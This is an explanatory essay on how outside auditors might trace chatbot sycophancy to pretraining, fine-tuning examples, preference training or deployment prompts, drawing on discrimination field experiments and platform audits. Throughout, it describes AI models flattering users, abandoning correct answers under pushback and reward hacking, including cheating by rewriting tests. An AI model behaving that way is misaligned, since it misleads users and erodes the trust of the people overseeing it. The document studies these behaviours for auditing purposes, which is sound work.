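# Inferring the training causes of chatbot behaviour through outside audits

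## What an outside researcher is trying to infer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which companies train to converse with people. Many of these chatbots flatter users by praising weak ideas or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Anyone can measure it by sending messages and reading the replies. Researchers call this black-box access because it doesn't reveal the model's internals, its training data or the scores used to train it. Working out why a chatbot flatters users is harder, because that depends on how the company trained the model and what it was trying to achieve.

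ChatGPT users already have theories about why it flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum not affiliated with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Some users called flattery a by-product of training, in which human raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them. Some blamed the training text, which they saw as the product of a society that values pleasantness over accuracy. Many thought OpenAI had made a business decision to keep people engaged and subscribed, and one of them cited an instruction to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, to match the user's "vibe". A few blamed users for rewarding flattery. The study is a better guide to which theories circulate than to how common each one is. The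 human-rater theory made up roughly 0.05% of the discussion by its keyword counts, and it gives no figure for the business theory.

People who read the same chatbot replies can disagree about who is to blame for them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), an interview study, 34 users aged 18 to 29 read the same scripted exchanges, each containing some manipulative behaviour. When the chatbot posed as a qualified authority, 22 held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When the chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. One participant thought the company had made the model do it intentionally and another suspected a "technical issue", but the scripts contained nothing that could show who was right.

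### How a chatbot is made, and where a behaviour can enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. It can also pick up habits that are common in the training text. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) give racial prejudice and stigma about mental illness as examples in *Technological folie à deux*. People also flatter one another in writing, so a model could pick up that habit too.

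Post-training turns this text predictor into a chatbot. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". If many of them open with a compliment, the model learns to do the same, whether or not anybody chose them for that reason. If an older model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up its habits.

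The next stage of training uses human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Dohnány and colleagues point to raters' confirmation bias, the preference for information that supports what one already believes, and observe that validation feels good to raters. A reward model that accurately predicts such raters' choices will give agreement a higher score.

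In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the developer's system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers train directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Some add rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights matter as much as the signals themselves. A behaviour can therefore appear because one signal favours it, or because a change in the weights weakens another signal that had held it back.

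Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this stage does to a bias among raters. They start from a reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this stage. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

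Suppose, for illustration, that the reference model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies, and raters prefer the endorsing reply to the correcting one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, converts that preference into a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5, so at β = 5 the chatbot endorses the false claim in about 65% of replies. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore become the chatbot's usual behaviour. But if the reference model never endorsed the claim, the odds would start at zero, and the chatbot would not endorse it after training either.

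A behaviour can have more than one training cause, meaning a part of training (data, reward or procedure) without which the behaviour would be absent or much rarer. The example has two. Without the raters' lean, the rate would stay at 20%, and without the tendency that the reference model already had, it would stay near zero. Most earlier research attributed flattery to preference training, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues from three openly documented models that pretraining and fine-tuning establish most of it. The paper adds that the stage matters for responsibility, because a fault in preference training points to what people like to hear, whereas a fault in the fine-tuning examples points to the developer who picked them.

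The deployment layer, added after training, is everything between the trained model and the user that can change behaviour. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation), memory of earlier chats, filters, and routing that sends some messages to a different model. This layer may contribute a good deal to a flattering reply, but someone with black-box access sees only the combined result of training and deployment.

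### Two meanings of reward hacking

Researchers often file sycophancy under "reward hacking", a term with a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, optimising a proxy, or stand-in, for the real goal makes performance on the real goal worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Under that reward, cleaning the attic (one point) beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (no points), although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. The paper formally defines a proxy as hackable if there are two possible ways of behaving that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Typically, both scores rise at first, and then the true one collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

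*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking when the optimised system does worse on the true reward than a reference policy would have done. In its traffic example, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flows faster, but the cars on the ramps do not move at all, and the outcome is worse than with ordinary human driving.

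In the looser sense, reward hacking is any behaviour that training reinforced because it scored well on the reward used, even though it does not serve what the developer wanted. A single verbal tic can count, even if the chatbot is better than its predecessor in every other respect. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a reward that favours the word "genuinely" more than the developers meant it to. The looser sense is more useful for questions about flattery and odd phrases, because such habits seldom ruin a model's performance as a whole.

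The same post separates reward hacking from cheating on a task, such as rewriting the tests that a piece of code is supposed to pass, though people often use one name for both. A model can learn to cheat without any faulty reward, for instance by training on documents that describe cheating. Cheating is visible in a model's behaviour, but reward hacking "can't be diagnosed in isolation from a training process", since the diagnosis involves the model, the reward it trained on, and the reward the developers would have wanted. An outside researcher has access only to the model, and only through its replies.

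Much of the literature overlooks this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists it as a subtype and gives signs of it, such as echoing the user's opinions or reversing a correct statement after pushback. These are reasonable signs of sycophancy but poor evidence of reward hacking, because a chatbot whose flattery came from example answers or a system prompt would show all of them.

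### The rival explanations

Attribution involves asking both which part of training increased the behaviour and whether the developer wanted it. People tend to treat these as one question. Users who call flattery a by-product of human ratings or a business decision, for example, are answering both at once. But identifying the stage responsible does not show whether the developer intended the behaviour. A developer who wants a warm, admiring chatbot can write warm examples, reward warmth or ask for it in the system prompt, and each of these methods can also produce flattery by accident.

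Intended behaviour here means behaviour the developer aimed for, as shown by records made before the behaviour became controversial. The date matters because a company under criticism has reasons to describe its earlier aims favourably. Relevant records include published statements of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and internal instructions to raters.

| Explanation | Where the behaviour entered | Did the developer want it? | How it might produce flattery |
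|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Any stage of training, or the deployment layer | Yes | Staff decide on an encouraging tone and choose examples and rewards to match |
| Reward hacking | Preference training or reinforcement learning | No | Raters prefer agreement, and the reward passes their preference on |
| Inherited from data | Pretraining text or fine-tuning examples | No | Example answers happen to open with compliments |
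| Deployment layer | System prompt, memory, filters or routing | Perhaps | An instruction to match the user's mood turns into agreement |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of using goblin metaphors that began with a reward and could then spread through reused fine-tuning data. The deployment layer also included an instruction meant to suppress it.

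The business theory is the hardest to classify because it depends on what the company wanted. Suppose a company adds users' thumbs-up ratings to its reward, and the chatbot then flatters more. This is reward hacking if the company wanted accurate and useful answers, but the flattery is intended if the company wanted people to spend longer with the product and saw flattery as the way to achieve that. The ratings, the training run and every reply could be identical in both cases. A company might also want longer conversations without ever having thought about flattery, and then even a full set of internal records might not settle what it wanted.

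How the developer responded to a behaviour is a separate finding from how the behaviour arose. A behaviour is "known and kept" if it arose by accident but the developer noticed it and released the model anyway. Keeping the behaviour does not turn the accident into a design, but it changes what the developer has to answer for, and it may be what many users mean by a business decision. Test results, staff reports and the minutes of launch decisions are better evidence of it than any training data could be. The developer's knowledge can also be partial. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no one in that testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

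### When an observation counts as evidence

Since several explanations can predict the same replies, an auditor needs a way to tell which observations help distinguish between them. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that evidence shifts the balance between two hypotheses only through this ratio, however probable the observation was in absolute terms.

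Suppose a chatbot praises 80% of the business plans that users show it. The developer may have wanted an encouraging assistant. Alternatively, the developer may have wanted frank advice, but raters enjoyed hearing their own plans praised and the reward model learned to reward praise. If both explanations predict praise 80% of the time, each reply with praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is 1, and each reply without praise has a ratio of 0.2/0.2, also 1. The ratios for a thousand replies therefore multiply to 1, leaving a researcher's odds unchanged, whether they started even or at three to one that the developer intended the praise. The thousand replies are useful for measuring the behaviour, since they fix the rate of praise to within two or three percentage points, but they provide no evidence about which explanation is correct.

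Next, the researcher presents the same plans as a stranger's work. Suppose intended encouragement still predicts praise 80% of the time, while the accident predicts only 40%, because the raters had no stake in strangers' plans. Each reply without praise now favours the accident by three to one (0.6/0.2), and each reply with praise favours intention by two to one (0.8/0.4). If six of ten replies contain no praise, the combined ratio is 3⁶/2⁴, or about 46 to 1 for the accident. This is a conflict test, which uses cases where two explanations predict clearly different responses.

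*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known real case from machine learning. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, no number of successful runs could show whether the program was seeking the coin or just running right, but moving the coin could.

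The weak point of the business-plan example is that it stipulates the 80% and the 40%, which someone would have to derive for a real chatbot. "Reward hacking" covers many possible faults in a reward, some of which would also produce praise for strangers' plans. "Intended" covers many possible intentions, including an intention to please the paying customer in particular. Statisticians call these composite hypotheses, and they give no definite probability for a result until someone decides how much weight each version deserves. An auditor who reports odds of 46 to 1 has therefore compared two specific explanations, and a third may fit the replies just as well. The auditor has what statisticians call identification only when the available data are compatible with just one of the rival explanations.

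Some researchers think well-designed outside experiments can find the cause of a behaviour without inside access. Others think so many combinations of data, reward and intention lead to the same outputs that only the developer's records can distinguish them. Still others think the effects of flattery on people matter more than its cause, and that auditors should focus on measuring those effects.

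## The case for outside experiments: discrimination testing

Economists who study hiring have long faced a version of the chatbot auditor's problem. They want to know whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently, and why, but they cannot watch an employer decide. Survey data on jobs and wages do not settle the question, because employers see much about applicants that surveys don't record. Two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to the person hiring. Guryan and Charles (2013), in *Taste-Based or Statistical Discrimination*, argue that regressions on such data do not measure discrimination convincingly or show how much of it comes from dislike.

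In-person paired testing gets round this by supplying the applicants. Researchers send two people, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job. They match the pair on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and coach them for several days to interview alike. Minority testers tend to do worse. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes weaknesses in this method before proposing an alternative. Coaching can't make two people identical. Testers also know what the study is for (in one study, their first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination), and a tester who expects rejection may behave differently in the interview. And because testers are expensive, studies use only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result.

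### Replacing people with paper

In a correspondence study, researchers send written applications instead of people. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually with four invented résumés each, for a total of 4,870. They chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black names by frequency, because many people did not identify them as such. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap about as large as the increase in callbacks associated with eight more years of work experience.

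Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés did not differ systematically in anything else, so the gap must come from the names. The strongest point in favour of outside experiments is that two researchers could show, without seeing any personnel files, that changing one feature of an application changes what employers do.

But names like Latoya or Emily can suggest social class as well as race, so employers might have been reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the education of mothers who gave their babies each name. Within each group of names, those given by better-educated mothers did no better. This counts against the class explanation, but the check is weak because each group had only nine names.

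The study also reveals little about any particular employer, since 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed an experiment to measure discrimination at individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties, with four Black–white pairs of applications per vacancy. Employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants, and a Black-sounding name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of these to be a false alarm.

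In their results, companies contacted men and women at the same rate on average, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools several chatbots could hide opposite biases in the same way.

The experiment also gave some clues about where in a company the problem lies. The racial gap varied little with the outside software that ran a company's hiring site, so screening algorithms probably did not produce the differences between companies. The gap was much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring. But companies chose whether to centralise, and those that did may differ in other ways. Kline and colleagues describe their target as unequal treatment "however motivated", and they acknowledge that they cannot identify the policies behind it from their data.

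### One gap, several reasons

Economists usually sort the reasons for discrimination into two kinds. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes hiring or dealing with members of a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses beliefs about the group to guess what the résumé leaves out. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that those beliefs may be wrong. They reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination and found that nearly half tried to separate taste from belief, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate. US law generally forbids discrimination as disparate treatment whether it comes from taste, accurate beliefs or inaccurate ones, but the remedies differ, because correct information may change a misinformed employer's mind but is unlikely to change a hostile one's.

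A callback gap cannot separate these reasons, and the model in the paper makes it clear why. An employer sees an imperfect signal of an applicant's ability, such as a test score, and combines it with a belief about the applicant's group. The employer then calls back anyone whose expected ability clears a bar. The lowest score that earns a callback is

s = ((τ + η)/η)·u − (τ/η)·μ

where u is the bar, μ is the average ability the employer expects of the group, τ is how tightly the employer thinks ability clusters around that average, and η is how precise the employer takes the score to be. With u = 6, μ = 5, τ = 0.5 and η = 2, the cut-off is 6.25.

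Suppose the employer applies that cut-off to one group but demands 6.75 from another. The employer may dislike the second group, expecting the same average ability in both groups but setting the second group's bar at 6.4. Or the employer may have a low opinion of the second group, setting the bar at 6 for everyone but expecting that group's average ability to be 3. That opinion is accurate if the true average is 3 and mistaken if it is 4.5. The employer would make the same decision at any given score in all three cases, so a million more applications of this kind would not show which explanation is right.

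More detailed patterns in the data can help distinguish between explanations, up to a point. In Boston and Chicago, a better résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%. Simple versions of both theories predict a larger gain for Black names. An employer who rejects applicants out of dislike loses more when the applicant is better, and an employer with low expectations of a group should learn more from good credentials. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that busy employers might stop reading when they reach a Black-sounding name and so never see the credentials, but nobody had set out to test this explanation.

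### Changing what the employer knows

A better approach, proposed by Bohren and colleagues, is to show some employers one piece of evidence about each applicant and others several pieces of the same kind, for example one customer review or five. With more reviews, an employer relies less on beliefs about the group, but any dislike of the group remains. In the example above, the two groups' cut-offs are 0.5 apart with one review, whether the reason is dislike or low expectations. With ten reviews, the formula gives a gap of 0.41 for dislike and 0.05 for low expectations, which makes this a conflict test.

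The extra evidence has to be of the same kind. Adding an exam score to a degree would not work, because the employer may think exams are more informative about one group than the other. More reviews also cannot show whether the employer's beliefs are accurate. To find out, researchers have to ask employers what they believe and compare the answers with the truth, or tell them the truth and see what they do.

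Bohren and colleagues did both in an online experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, saw profiles of 20 of these workers and said what they would pay for each. Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. An economist using the usual method, which compares pay with actual performance, would infer prejudice against Americans. But the employers believed that Indians would outscore Americans by 2.72 points, which is more than enough to account for the difference in pay.

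The researchers then told the employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers, and the premium for Indian workers fell by half. They did not ask about beliefs again, so the remaining half might reflect a preference or a belief that had only partly shifted. Some employers may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, the experiment overturned the diagnosis that the usual method would have given, using only what the employers said and did. These employers were willing to answer questions about their beliefs, but a company under investigation might well refuse.

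### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly randomised correspondence study. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets it out in detail. Employers care about the qualities a résumé leaves out as well as those it shows. Suppose these hidden qualities have the same average in both groups but vary more among white applicants, and employers know this. If the résumés are weak, only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities are worth interviewing, and more of the white applicants will have them. If the résumés are strong, employers mainly worry about unusually bad hidden qualities, and more of the white applicants will have those too.

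In Neumark's version, the chance of a callback is Φ((x − c)/σ), where x is the quality of the résumé, c is the employer's bar, σ is the spread of the hidden part of applicants' quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. His simulations set σ at 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. For résumés one unit below the bar, the callback rates are 25% for white applicants and 16% for Black applicants. One unit above the bar, they are 75% and 84%. The employer holds everyone to the same bar, but a study using the weaker résumés would report discrimination against Black applicants, and a study using the stronger ones would report discrimination in their favour.

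Neumark responds by varying the quality of the résumés on purpose. When hidden qualities vary more within a group, callbacks for that group are less sensitive to visible qualifications. The researcher can therefore estimate the relative spread of hidden qualities by comparing how strongly callbacks respond to qualifications in each group, then remove the distortion from unequal spreads and estimate the discrimination that remains. The method assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. A researcher who varies several qualifications can partly check this, because a difference in spread alone would scale all their effects by the same factor.

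The correction strengthens the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants in the Boston and Chicago data. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied it to the ten studies that had suitable data. The findings for housing held up, but just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The corrected estimates are less precise than the originals, so some of those changes may be noise. The objection is still serious, and most correspondence studies never collected the data needed to answer it.

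### A conflict test for flattery

A chatbot is in some respects easier to test than an employer. Kline and colleagues spaced their applications a day or two apart so that companies would not notice them. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times with its memory switched off, and can change one phrase and measure the effect precisely. But the effect is harder to explain, because the auditor wants to learn about a training process that is already over, whereas the economists wanted to know an employer's present motives.

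An auditor can build a conflict test for flattery from questions where a developer's published rules require disagreement but a human rater would probably prefer agreement. In its Model Spec, for example, OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic and to keep the facts in an answer to an objective question the same however the user phrases it. OpenAI had published that guidance by February 2025, before its GPT-4o update made flattery a public controversy, so it is reasonable evidence of what the company intended.

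Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot whether a fund that loses 50% one year and gains 50% the next is back where it started. It is not, since 100 falls to 50 and then rises only to 75, but many people would say it is, and a hurried rater might like a chatbot to agree. One version of the message contains only the question, a second adds "I think it is", and a third adds "I think it isn't". The auditor does the same with many other questions and counts the correct answers. The percentages below are invented, but the direction of each change follows from the explanation.

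| Explanation | No opinion stated | User states the wrong answer | User states the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produced what the published rules ask for | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Raters preferred agreement, and the reward passed this on by accident | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| The company wanted an agreeable chatbot, whatever it published | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| Any stated opinion makes the answers more erratic | 90% | 80% | 80% |

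Heckman and Siegelman's work is the reason to consider whether the chatbot's answers have become erratic. An auditor who tried only wrong opinions would see accuracy fall and might call it flattery, when the extra sentence had just made the chatbot less reliable. Trying right opinions as well lets the auditor tell the two apart. The questions should also vary in difficulty, for much the same reason that Neumark varies résumés. If all the questions are so easy that the chatbot never gets one wrong, the user's opinion will appear to have no effect.

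Suppose the chatbot answers 12 of 20 questions correctly when the user states the wrong answer. The likelihood ratio for a 60% rate over a 90% rate is (0.6/0.9)¹² × (0.4/0.1)⁸, or about 500 to 1. Twenty questions are enough to cast serious doubt on whether training produced the behaviour the rules require. But the test cannot distinguish an accident of the reward from an unpublished wish for an agreeable chatbot, because the likelihood ratio between those explanations is exactly 1, however many questions the auditor asks. Fine-tuning examples or a system prompt could produce the same figures too. The auditor can partly check for the prompt by repeating the test through the developer interface, where the consumer product's system prompt is normally absent.

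The auditor can learn more by measuring what raters prefer instead of guessing, much as Bohren and colleagues asked employers what they believed. The auditor would recruit people, show them an agreeing and a correcting reply to each question, and record how often they choose the agreeing one. If preference training caused the flattery, the chatbot should agree most often on the questions where raters most often prefer agreement. In the earlier example based on the account of Shapira and colleagues, a 60% preference among raters raised agreement from 20% to about 65%. An even split would have left it at 20%, and a 70% preference would have raised it to about 95%. There is no obvious reason why a general instruction to be agreeable would produce that pattern.

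A close match across several hundred questions would be real evidence about the stage of training responsible, probably the best that a purely outside test of this kind could offer. The inference would depend on the recruited raters resembling the company's own, who may have worked from confidential instructions, and on the chatbot having started from similar rates of agreement across the questions, which nobody can check without the reference model. A match would still not show whether the company intended the flattery.

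Real audits have so far been better at measuring flattery than at tracing it to its causes in training. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models, in part by presenting the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. A consistent moral view, however lenient, could not produce that result, so the paired design shows that the user's side of the story changed the verdict.

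The researchers also found that preference datasets reward this kind of flattery, so preference training is a plausible cause. But a company's own preference data may differ from the datasets in the study, and a model could have learned to take the storyteller's side from advice columns or fine-tuning examples. Outsiders cannot tell from the replies which of these happened in any of the 11 models, or whether the companies knew about the behaviour when they released the models.

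## The case for outside experiments: platform audits

By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were booking flights through SABRE, a computer system that belonged to American Airlines but also listed other airlines' flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American one, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. They could not prove from this that the bias was planned, but American's president, Robert Crandall, confirmed it when he told Congress that favouring the airline's own flights was the reason for having the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

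Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, use this history to argue that researchers should test internet platforms much as economists test employers. Platforms are more like chatbots than employers are, because the researcher is usually studying one company's product and much of the product's behaviour comes from patterns learned from data.

### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs, which differ mainly in how much the researcher controls.

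| Design | What the researcher does | What it holds fixed | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code | The written rules | The data that the rules act on |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys ordinary users or collects what they saw | Nothing | Every other difference between the users |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and records the results | The requests | How the platform treats real users with histories |
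| Sock-puppet audit | Runs invented accounts with chosen traits | Everything about the accounts except the trait under study | Whether the platform treats them like real people |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | The tasks | The people's own histories, devices and locations |

A code audit can settle less than one might expect, even though it sounds like the most direct kind. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some ended up running data through it to find out. Code would help even less with a chatbot, because the program that runs a language model is much the same whether or not the model flatters people. The difference is in the billions of numbers set during training.

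Researchers don't change anything in a user audit, so causes are hard to separate. If poorer users get worse search results, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Scraping doesn't involve random assignment either, but it is good for mapping what a platform contains. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.

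Sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits can be true experiments. Researchers can give two invented accounts identical histories apart from one trait, or pay people in different countries to run the same search. Sandvig and colleagues preferred paying people, largely because they thought automated accounts might break platforms' terms of service and US computer-crime law. But invented accounts give tighter control, because recruits bring their own histories.

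In two of the most informative audits, the researchers bought Facebook ads and worked from the statistics that Facebook gives any advertiser. These audits don't fit neatly into any of the five designs.

### Finding where Facebook's skew came from

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. It runs an auction for each advertising slot, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. An advertisement for a lumberjack's job may therefore reach mostly men even though the employer asked to reach everyone.

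*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) examines three reasons why Facebook might show a job advertisement to more men than women. Other advertisers may be outbidding the employer for women's attention. Men may click on the advertisement more, leading Facebook's system to show it to more men. Or the system may have predicted from the picture that men would be interested, before anyone had seen the advertisement.

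The researchers first tested the effect of competition by running the same advertisement on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male on the smallest budgets and under 45% male on the largest, so the price of reaching women can skew an audience by itself. In each later experiment, they gave all the advertisements the same budget and target audience and ran them at the same time, so that competition would affect them equally.

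The researchers also compared an advertisement about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics, removing the text, headline and image and then putting them back. With only a web link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding audience was 48% male and the cosmetics audience 40% male. Adding the images made the bodybuilding audience more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female. In another run, they swapped the images after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender balance of the two audiences had reversed, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

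This pointed to automated classification of the images, but users had still seen the pictures and might have reacted in ways the researchers could not measure. So Ali and colleagues made 98% transparent copies of five images stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. If delivery depended on users' reactions, the transparent images should all have reached similar audiences, whereas if it depended on software reading the files, they should have split the audience as the visible ones did.

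When the researchers targeted all adult US users, the "male" images reached an audience that was roughly 60% male and the "female" images one that was roughly 45% male, with no detectable difference between visible and transparent versions. It is hard to see how users' reactions could explain this, since the transparent images looked like white squares to them. The experiment is a very good conflict test because the researchers found an input that the two possible causes, the software and the users, would register differently.

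The result traces the skew to Facebook's automated predictions, but doesn't show what the software learned them from. Facebook uses records of how people responded to past advertisements to steer new ones, so years of clicks by men and women may well have shaped the classifier. Ali and colleagues say they don't know how it works. Similarly, an auditor who showed that a chatbot's flattery came from the trained model, and not from anything the current user had done, still wouldn't know what in the training had caused it.

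### Separating qualifications from optimisation

Ali and colleagues advertised real jobs. In the most extreme cases, their advertisements for lumber-industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and their advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. A platform could defend such figures by arguing that more of the people qualified for lumber work are men. This defence might succeed, because US law lets employers advertise according to genuine occupational qualifications.

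In an experiment reported in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) advertised pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but are held by different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of the Domino's drivers were men and more than half of the Instacart drivers were women. The researchers showed both advertisements to the same audience at the same time. Anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other, so qualifications could not explain a difference in who saw each advertisement.

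They did the same with software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix and with sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller, running each pair of advertisements three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook runs, the advertisement for the company or industry that employed more women was shown to a larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference, and the difference in the ninth was barely significant.

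The contrast suggests that the method does not always create a skew. But the evidence on LinkedIn is weaker, because LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender. Imana and colleagues had to infer it from location, by targeting men in one half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other. In one set of runs they could infer gender for only about 300 to 500 views of each advertisement, so they could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

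Facebook also lets advertisers choose an objective. Imana and colleagues first chose "conversions", which directs Facebook to look for people likely to act on the advertisement. When they chose "reach" instead, which aims to show it to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant gap. The advertiser's choice therefore seems to have caused some of the skew, but not all of it. In this audit, outsiders could change part of what the system was optimising and see how the output changed. Chatbot auditors have no equivalent option, because they cannot ask for the same model trained on a different reward.

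The study's paired design rules out a defence based on qualifications, but it does not distinguish between two other explanations. Facebook's system may have learned from biased historical data, or it may have correctly predicted that women would respond more often to Instacart.

### Separating the platform's effect from the user's choices

Users' own choices complicate audits of recommendation systems. Some YouTube viewers watch a lot of far-right video, and critics have blamed the recommendations. Earlier audits used bots that clicked on whatever YouTube recommended, and found some ideological bias. But they could not show how much the recommendations increased far-right viewing, because nobody knew what a comparable viewer would have watched without the recommendations.

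Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, supplied the comparison. They chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, another took a random one from the sidebar, and the third took a random one from the homepage.

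On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the bot copying the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's habits. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like any centrist viewer's, but their homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

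This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not pushing such viewers further than they were already going. The researchers also attribute the difference between the bots to the viewers' preferences, but this is less certain, because real viewers had presumably found some of their videos through earlier recommendations, which may have shaped their tastes. YouTube also changed its system substantially in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version to test it.

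In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people directly what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets holds constant whom the user follows. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

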